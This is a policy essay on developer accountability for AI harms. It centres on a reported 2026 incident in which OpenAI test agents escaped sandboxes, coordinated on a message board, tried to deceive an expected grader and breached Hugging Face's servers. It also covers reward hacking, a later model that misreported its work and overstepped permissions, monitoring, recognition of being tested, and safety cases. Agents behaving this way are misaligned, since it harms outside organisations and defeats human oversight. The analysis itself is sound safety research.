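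Axios compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. In a hypothetical example, two equally strong companies each decide whether to race or slow down. The figures are one company's profits in billions of dollars.

| The company's choice | If the rival slows down | If the rival races |
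|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 30 | 5 |
| Race | 40 | 20 |

Racing earns the company 10 billion dollars more if its rival slows down and 15 billion more if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and make 20 billion each, although each could have made 30 billion if they had agreed to slow down. The dilemma explains why a profit-seeking company would race, but it doesn't show that the company had no choice, since it would have made a profit of 5 billion even if it had slowed down alone.

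The table also leaves out the effects on everyone else. If racing protects 15 billion dollars of the company's profit but exposes the public to another 60 billion dollars of expected harm, the added harm is four times the profit protected. A haulage firm that makes its drivers skip sleep because its rivals do the same is in a similar position. People might judge it less harshly than a firm that did so without that pressure, but few would say the pressure excused a fatal crash. The excuse would be stronger if slowing down would destroy the company and the added risk to the public were small.

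An AI company under competitive pressure can stop for weeks when it has a strong enough reason. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach by the company's own agents had forced it to pause model training. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of one of its own after officials raised concerns. These cases don't show that a company could stop for a year and keep its investors. American companies and officials also fear that a longer pause would give China the lead.

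Anthropic gives a different and better argument for dropping its pledge, which is that pausing alone could be worse for the public. In the example, the company's racing adds 60 billion dollars of expected harm. Suppose that slowing down would send its customers to a more careless rival and deprive the world of its safety research, together adding 70 billion dollars of expected harm. The company would then do less harm by continuing to race.

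That is a justification, a claim that the company did the right thing. An excuse would concede that it did something wrong but deny that it deserves full blame. A company that says it considered both options and chose the better one can't also plead that it lacked control. It then has to defend its estimates of whether customers would have moved to a more careless rival and how much the safety research reduced the risk. The justification would fail if the true figure for slowing down were 50 billion instead of 70 billion, and the company has a large financial interest in the higher number.

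Anthropic concedes in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its pledge because of a forecast. It also says that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. If so, competition is a reason for outsiders to hold every leading developer to the same standard rather than an excuse for any developer to escape it.

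The developers also create much of the pressure they complain about, because each company's releases make its rivals feel unable to wait. Five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California made a similar point in September 2026 in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They said that the companies had a "moral responsibility" to deal with challenges "they have set in motion", and called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately, with independent checks. The employees' letter had asked the government to prepare the tools for such an agreement.

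A single company can't make its rivals sign an agreement. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the letter, also cited antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as an obstacle. But a company can propose terms, offer to let inspectors verify its compliance, and support a law that would bind everyone. If it does all that and its rivals refuse, competition considerably reduces its blame. If it lobbies against such a law while telling the public that it can't slow down alone, it has helped create the situation it uses as an excuse.

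Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks even the letter was too mild. He compares AI to a bridge that some experts give a 2–20% chance of disaster and others more than 90%, and says the authorities would close such a bridge at once. The comparison assumes that these estimates deserve as much trust as an engineer's, and many people in the industry would reject them. But a developer who accepted them could hardly justify continuing on the grounds that a competitor was building the same technology.

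### Harm without a single author

Diminished human control does excuse individual developers for some collective harms. Suppose that over ten years, 10,000 employers each replace part of their staff with agents from five developers. Wages supply a shrinking share of the country's tax revenue, and a later government, which no longer needs so many educated workers, cuts spending on schools. Every agent did what its employer asked. If one developer had refused to sell, the employers would probably have bought from the other four. No test before release could have predicted the school cuts, and it would be unfair to blame any one developer for them.

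*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control in similar terms, as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. It argues that much of the work of managing this risk would have to happen "downstream", in how society adopts AI and whether people's basic needs are met. Governments would have to do most of that through taxes, welfare and labour law. Developers have no authority over schools, and most people would not want them to have any.

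A developer does have information that the government lacks. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Developers could estimate part of this from their own records, much as Anthropic's researchers searched a week of conversations for signs of disempowerment. Each of the five developers in the example would see only its own customers, but a regulator could require estimates from all five before each major release and add them up. The regulator might then notice the shift away from human workers years before it affected the school budget.

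## What happened when AI agents did harm before release?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers over a period of days. A model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. OpenAI has since described several occasions when its staff could have intervened.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The victim was Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. During the tests, it switches off the safeguards that customers would encounter, because they would hide what the model can do. It instead runs each agent in a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment that was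 supposed to keep these agents off the internet.

Each task asked an agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data by exploiting a particular weakness. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, because there are 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They found that the service that supplied them all with software also let them leave notes for each other and reach the internet. Of the tasks they discussed in these notes, 93% were among the unsolved 198.

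Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later examined the agents' conduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

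The agents worked out within hours how to produce the hidden data for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes the test, and expected an automated grader to read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. They spent days on ways to deceive this grader, although OpenAI wasn't running one. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the grader, while OpenAI's report puts more weight on the agents' wish to find the answers. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in the answers, but an AI system classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work closely.

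On 11 July an agent extracted login details from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of other agents dropped their own projects to help. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place on the servers to administrator-level control of several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

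Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But Wijk and colleagues found that agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined in anyway.

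### What OpenAI knew, and when

The first signs came two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and the internet access.

On 26 June agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Staff then discovered how much control the agents had, took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By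 8 July agents were back on the internet, and they then exploited another previously unknown flaw.

OpenAI had 14 days between the alert and the first break-in at Hugging Face, and it suspended cyber evaluations for about two of those days.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents that were by then breaking into OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

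OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents had broken in, which accounted for most of the delay. Once it understood what had happened, it told the victim the same day and everyone else a day later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and didn't act on them. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring, which has AI systems read the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but an alert alone might not have prevented the breach, since the alert on 27 June also worked and the run still continued.

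### Six days on site

The outside investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, because the company offered more data after they pointed out gaps. They received the message board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, over dates that OpenAI chose. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The independent report therefore contains no judgement on the decisions to let the run continue on 27 June and to restart on 7 July, which matter most to whether the developer was at fault. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators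 state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators had AI agents read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive request to change Hugging Face's code without making the deception clear. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model lied to them.

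To check whether they had the right transcripts, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The scale of the collaboration is therefore hard to doubt, but claims about the agents' motives are less certain because they depend much more on the AI readers' judgement.

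### Other incidents and slower disclosures

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April.

In another case, OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, with roughly 17,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story on 4 September, and that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks, according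 to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who reported it first | Who acknowledged that its agents did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI, on 21 July |
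| Posts on the German wiki | By August | 4 September | Outside researchers | OpenAI, on 5 September |
| Escape during training | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI | OpenAI |

The last column records only who admitted to having caused the incident, not who accepted blame for it.

In two of the four cases, outsiders revealed the incident before the developer did. The Next Web notes that the European code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour, and then published a disclosure framework on 16 September. Outsiders can cite a company's own framework when it fails to disclose an incident, but the framework does not by itself give them the power to force disclosure.

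By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those warnings matter because an organisation can't replace a stolen password if it doesn't know about the theft.

### The pauses, and how they ended

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Other research continued, and the company restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. The new controls increase the computing needed for parts of training by an average of 20% (Fortune,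 2026), so the company has a continuing financial reason to loosen them.

Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's controls failed again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its environments. Some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that weaknesses let agents "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet". The company made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit without being detected by its monitors. This does not rule out routes that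 would take more effort to exploit undetected.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that they had found a flaw in a pilot review earlier in the year that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Would a check before release have helped?

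A duty that applied only to models intended for release would not have covered the research model. It would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, but perhaps only as customers use it. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. A regulator could therefore have examined the finished product and reasonably approved it without learning about the danger in the test environment.

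Stricter checks at release might make that danger worse. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to gather the sort of evidence a regulator would want. If a law demanded more evidence about dangerous abilities without requiring safer tests, developers would run more agents with their safeguards off.

The check would have to come before a risky test starts or, in this case, restarts. If OpenAI had needed an outside reviewer's approval to resume on 7 July, the reviewer could have asked what the agents had been doing with their administrator access, which might have revealed the message board. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance, so a reviewer who spoke only to them could have missed it too. The reviewer would have needed to see the logs or talk to the staff who had investigated the alert on 27 June.

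No reviewer could have identified the next flaw in advance, since nobody knew it existed. It would have been better to ask what would stop the agents if the rebuilt service had another flaw. OpenAI now accepts that cutting off direct internet access was not enough while agents could still reach shared services connected to the internet.

### Lost control and human decisions

Nobody at OpenAI directed the attack or knew about it while it was happening, and in that sense the company had lost control of its agents. But people there had made the choices that let the agents communicate, escape and go unnoticed. They gave separate agents the same login for a shared service, so the agents could set up the first message board without breaking into anything. They let some agents work on hard tasks for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. They also focused the monitoring of agents' reasoning on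 internal coding work and largely left out research tests.

OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded its models for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software it couldn't see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned the reward. OpenAI's later review found that cheating had become more common during the training runs that led to the attack.

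Some of these choices deserve more blame than others. Sharing a login was careless, but in April the company had little reason to expect that agents would use it to organise. By 5 July it knew that agents in this test had seized administrator control of a service and held it for over a week. Two days later it let the test resume with tens of thousands of agents. It had foreseen this kind of harm and blocked the routes it knew about, so it can't fairly claim that another escape was unimaginable.

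OpenAI's best defence is that a busy security team sees many alerts, and that the notes between agents look more sinister in hindsight. It would be particularly unfair to blame whoever was on call on 27 June, the kind of person Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After the attack, OpenAI planned to define which behaviour staff must escalate and to clarify who may stop a test. If those rules were missing or unclear in June, the fault lies mainly with the people who ran the system without clear rules. Staff alerted by the new monitoring must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

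The escape in September is better evidence for the critics. It happened after two months of repairs by a company with strong reasons to get them right, and OpenAI's agents then found more ways out. Developers may be unable to guarantee that they can contain their most capable agents, but they still decide how many to run, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. OpenAI showed twice that it could stop running them.

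### Disclosure as accountability

OpenAI presents the August pause as proof that it keeps its promises. It had committed to slow or stop work it could not sufficiently safeguard, and says that after the Hugging Face incident "we put this commitment into action". Its conduct partly supports this claim, since it published an account that embarrassed it, let outsiders read over a thousand transcripts, and gave up weeks of training. Wijk and colleagues thought its openness set a strong precedent, though they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

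In Bovens's terms, OpenAI explained itself at length and outsiders could ask it some questions, but it chose most of the consequences itself. METR wants more than this, and has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

OpenAI decided which repairs were sufficient and resumed training on 1 October, but did not announce this until 23 October. By then the agents had been running for three weeks, so any objection from Hugging Face in response to the announcement would have come too late to prevent the restart.

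## What should a developer have to show before release?

OpenAI said it had found no route out that agents could trivially exploit undetected. Anyone with the power to object to its restart in October would have needed to examine the tests and reasoning behind that conclusion. Leading developers now publish policies on what they will test and how they will act on the results, so outsiders can at least follow the steps of a release decision.

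### From threshold to decision

The process starts with a frontier safety framework, a company's policy on how it will identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal form as an if-then rule. The company chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet if the model shows that sign. The company in the payroll example might write that if its agent breaks out of a sandbox in more than 1% of attempts, its monitoring must stop at least 99% of planted escapes before any customer can use the agent. Writing the rule before testing prevents the company from picking a standard that the agent happens to meet.

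OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches High in a dangerous field, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also do this during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

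Capability tests establish whether a model has crossed such a line. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that companies intend to test in ways that don't underestimate their models, since a poor result proves little if the testers gave the model bad tools or too little time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra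 was its first Critical model.

Safeguard tests then measure how well the protections work. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can keep trying. If each jailbreak had an 8.5% chance of working and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses automated classifiers to look for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, so the refusal rate alone doesn't measure how often an attack would get past all the safeguards.

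Someone then has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it to certain users or functions, or withhold it. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees the process. Naming one person to make this decision helps with the problem of many hands, because a reviewer can later ask her why she thought the evidence was good enough.

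A company needs a way to notice and stop trouble after a release. Classifiers check the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's Astra and interrupt anything that looks unauthorised. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that people using ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool Codex may then have to review the action, while tasks sent through another company's software stop. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

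False alarms are hard to avoid when violations are rare. If one task in a million involves a violation and the monitor wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000, users will see about 1,000 false alarms for every violation. They may get used to approving flagged actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study seem to have done. Stopping flagged tasks outright is safer, but then about 1,000 customers lose work for every violation the monitor prevents.

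### Building a safety case

In other safety-critical industries, the written argument for a system is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), "safe enough" means that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. A safety case can therefore succeed without proving that nothing will go wrong.

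Suppose the company in the payroll example wants to support the claim "this agent will not act outside its permissions". It could argue that its barriers hold, that the agent doesn't try to cross them, and that a monitor would stop it if it did. The test results below are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest objection | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach anything the customer has closed to it | Specialists spent a month trying to break out and rarely succeeded; the company closed the gaps they found | OpenAI's agents found new ways out after two months of repairs | Gaps nobody has found |
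| The agent doesn't try to get round its limits | It made no attempt in 3,000 test jobs that offered an easy way round | It may have recognised the tests | Rare attempts, or attempts only in real work |
| A monitor stops any attempt in time | It stopped 90% of the violations that testers planted | Testers planted only violations they could think of | Unfamiliar violations, or ones too quick to stop |

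The sub-claims support each other. Suppose the agent tries to get around its limits in one job in 1,000, finds a gap in one attempt in 100, and goes unnoticed by the monitor in one in ten of those cases. It would then get through in one job in a million. But multiplying these figures is valid only if the failures are independent, and an agent clever enough to find a gap may also be clever enough to hide from the monitor. If the monitor missed every attempt that found a gap, the rate would be ten times higher, at one job in 100,000. The company should therefore test the barriers and the monitor together, against the most capable agent it has.

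The wording of the claim matters as much as the evidence. The agent that wiped the wage records used access that the payroll firm had given it, so it technically never acted outside its permissions. Every line of the table could therefore be true even if 40,000 people went unpaid. A reviewer should ask the company either to define permissions by what the customer meant to allow, which is harder to test, or to make a separate claim about destructive actions that the agent's access permits.

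Stelling and colleagues note that safety cases for frontier AI typically rely on arguments about inability, control or alignment. The developer argues that the model can't do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. Inability is probably the simplest to test, but developers can't keep claiming it as models improve. OpenAI could once have argued that its models couldn't find serious new flaws in well-defended software, but it can't argue that about Astra.

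Arguments that a model won't try are less developed. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* introduces a sketch of one, written with researchers from the UK AI Safety Institute, METR and other organisations, and concedes that it lacks details a strong case would need. Apollo Research has since agreed to assess four related claims at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

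- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Clean test results would directly support only the claim about tests. To judge the other claims, the assessors also need training data, monitoring records and evidence from internal use.

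People who have to build an argument for safety may stop looking for evidence against it. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises this worry about motivated reasoning, which has a precedent in the nuclear industry. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research finding that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though the formal procedures were in order. The company could reduce this risk by having someone outside the agent's team write the column of objections.

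### What a clean test record proves

In the same discussion of safety cases, the researcher Joshua Clymer points out that a problem can be rare enough to escape testing but common enough to occur in use. Basic statistics shows how large that gap is. If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, set that chance to 5%:

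(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the tests would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million jobs at that rate |
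|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

An agent that completes 300 runs without a failure may never fail, but those runs alone can't rule out a failure rate of almost 1%. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the developer needs about 3 million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs if one of them fails. A large developer can afford 3 million runs at $1 each, but if each run is a day's work for the agent and costs $100, they cost $300 million.

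OpenAI's best evidence about Astra's conduct is a clean record of this kind. After the Hugging Face attack, it built "honeypot" tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, giving the model a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without the safeguards that customers encounter, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those systems in 56% of tests. Astra never did. OpenAI gives these rates without the number of runs, which matters more for some conclusions than for others. Ten runs would be enough to show that Astra behaves differently from Sol, because a model with Sol's rate would get through ten without an attempt only about once in 3,700 tries. But ten clean runs would still be compatible with attempts in up to 26% of cases. (For so few runs, 3/*n* slightly overstates the bound.)

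The runs also have to be independent. If a company gives its agent ten tasks and repeats each 30 times, it has 300 runs. But if the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, those runs amount to only ten observations, and up to 26% of similar tasks might still cause trouble.

### When the test differs from the job

Even 3 million clean runs prove little if they are unlike the agent's real work. A ten-minute test, for example, can't show what an agent will do after hours of being stuck. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to some of its staff. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

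OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and later restored limited access. It reports that doing better on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is encouraging because tests don't always predict behaviour outside them. But a company can build such tests only from failures it already knows about. The honeypots have the same limitation, since they come from an attack that everyone at OpenAI had studied.

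A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were in a test and adapted their behaviour to the grader they expected. But they had far more time than most tests allow, and the attack doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary safety testing.

The more often an agent recognises that it is being tested, the less its clean test runs show about how it will behave in real work. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 300 clean runs, only 30 show how it behaves when it thinks the job is real, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the clean runs provide no evidence about its real work.

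The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now wants developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested and to set thresholds that block further progress. Developers can look for signs of this recognition in a model's written reasoning, which may mention a possible test. OpenAI also proposes hiding that reasoning from the automated graders used in training. Otherwise, a model might earn better grades by leaving out such remarks, and the developer would lose the warning sign without changing the behaviour.

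### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because the way new abilities emerge in AI models makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The proposal would move the check from release to training, where it could have applied to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

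Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure. The training team argues that its alignment work, containment and monitoring are good enough. A colleague from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews.

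Under one rule, a run would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That would not have helped on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff responded to the alert and decided to let the run continue. The dissenting report looks more useful, because its writer would have had a reason to ask what agents were doing on a shared service they were not supposed to control. Another rule would require the company to be ready to pause all affected runs if it discovered something that undermined the safety case, such as a new security flaw. The discovery on 4 July would have been an obvious occasion for such a pause.

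The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need separate arguments for internal use and for release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the full version a good list to aim for, but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He wants a model's attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even if the barriers stop it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence against the sub-claim that the model doesn't try. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power to stop a run.

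According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers. It also said the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. It wrote that its judgements "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, but that wording doesn't make clear when the group's review is compulsory.

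### How the published frameworks scored

Such language is common in companies' safety frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, graded the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if, on each criterion, it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had committed to.

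| Area | What the framework should contain | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Ways to find both known and unknown dangers | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks them, and what they publish | 20% | 75% |

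Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and for loss of control they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable". For the payroll agent, a measurable limit might be one unrecoverable deletion per million jobs. A reviewer could then calculate that showing the agent meets this limit would take about 3 million test runs without such a deletion, but could not calculate a number for "acceptable" risk. On governance, the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

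The grades measure what companies have promised on paper, which may differ from what they do. They also depend on the chosen criteria, which follow a framework that one of the graders, Siméon Campos, helped develop. Anthropic's 34% therefore doesn't directly measure how careful it is compared with an airline. Combining the best practices from all the companies would give an overall score of 54%. The companies would find that score harder to dismiss, because at least one of them had already adopted each practice.

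Some of the graded frameworks have since changed. Anthropic's new version dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to address Californian and European law. It covers OpenAI's released models and some internal use, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. Companies should revise their frameworks as they learn, but Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Unless a company publishes each change with its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards.

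### Two decisions in September

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra under its framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then extended its monitoring to all of the model's work with tools and kept many tasks paused until it had moved them to safer environments. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating but said that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released Astra with restrictions, under which the model's most advanced cyber abilities would go first to a small group of testers and then to people doing defensive security work.

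Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In comments to the Wall Street Journal that Mowshowitz reproduces, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

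OpenAI released Astra, a model with record cyber abilities, but withheld a successor that behaved worse. The two decisions are consistent because part of the argument for releasing Astra was that it stayed within its limits, and OpenAI had called it "our most aligned model to date". That part of the argument fails for a model that exceeds its authority more often, even if every other safeguard stays the same. Each new version therefore needs its own tests, and since the successor was ready within weeks, a safety case can go out of date quickly.

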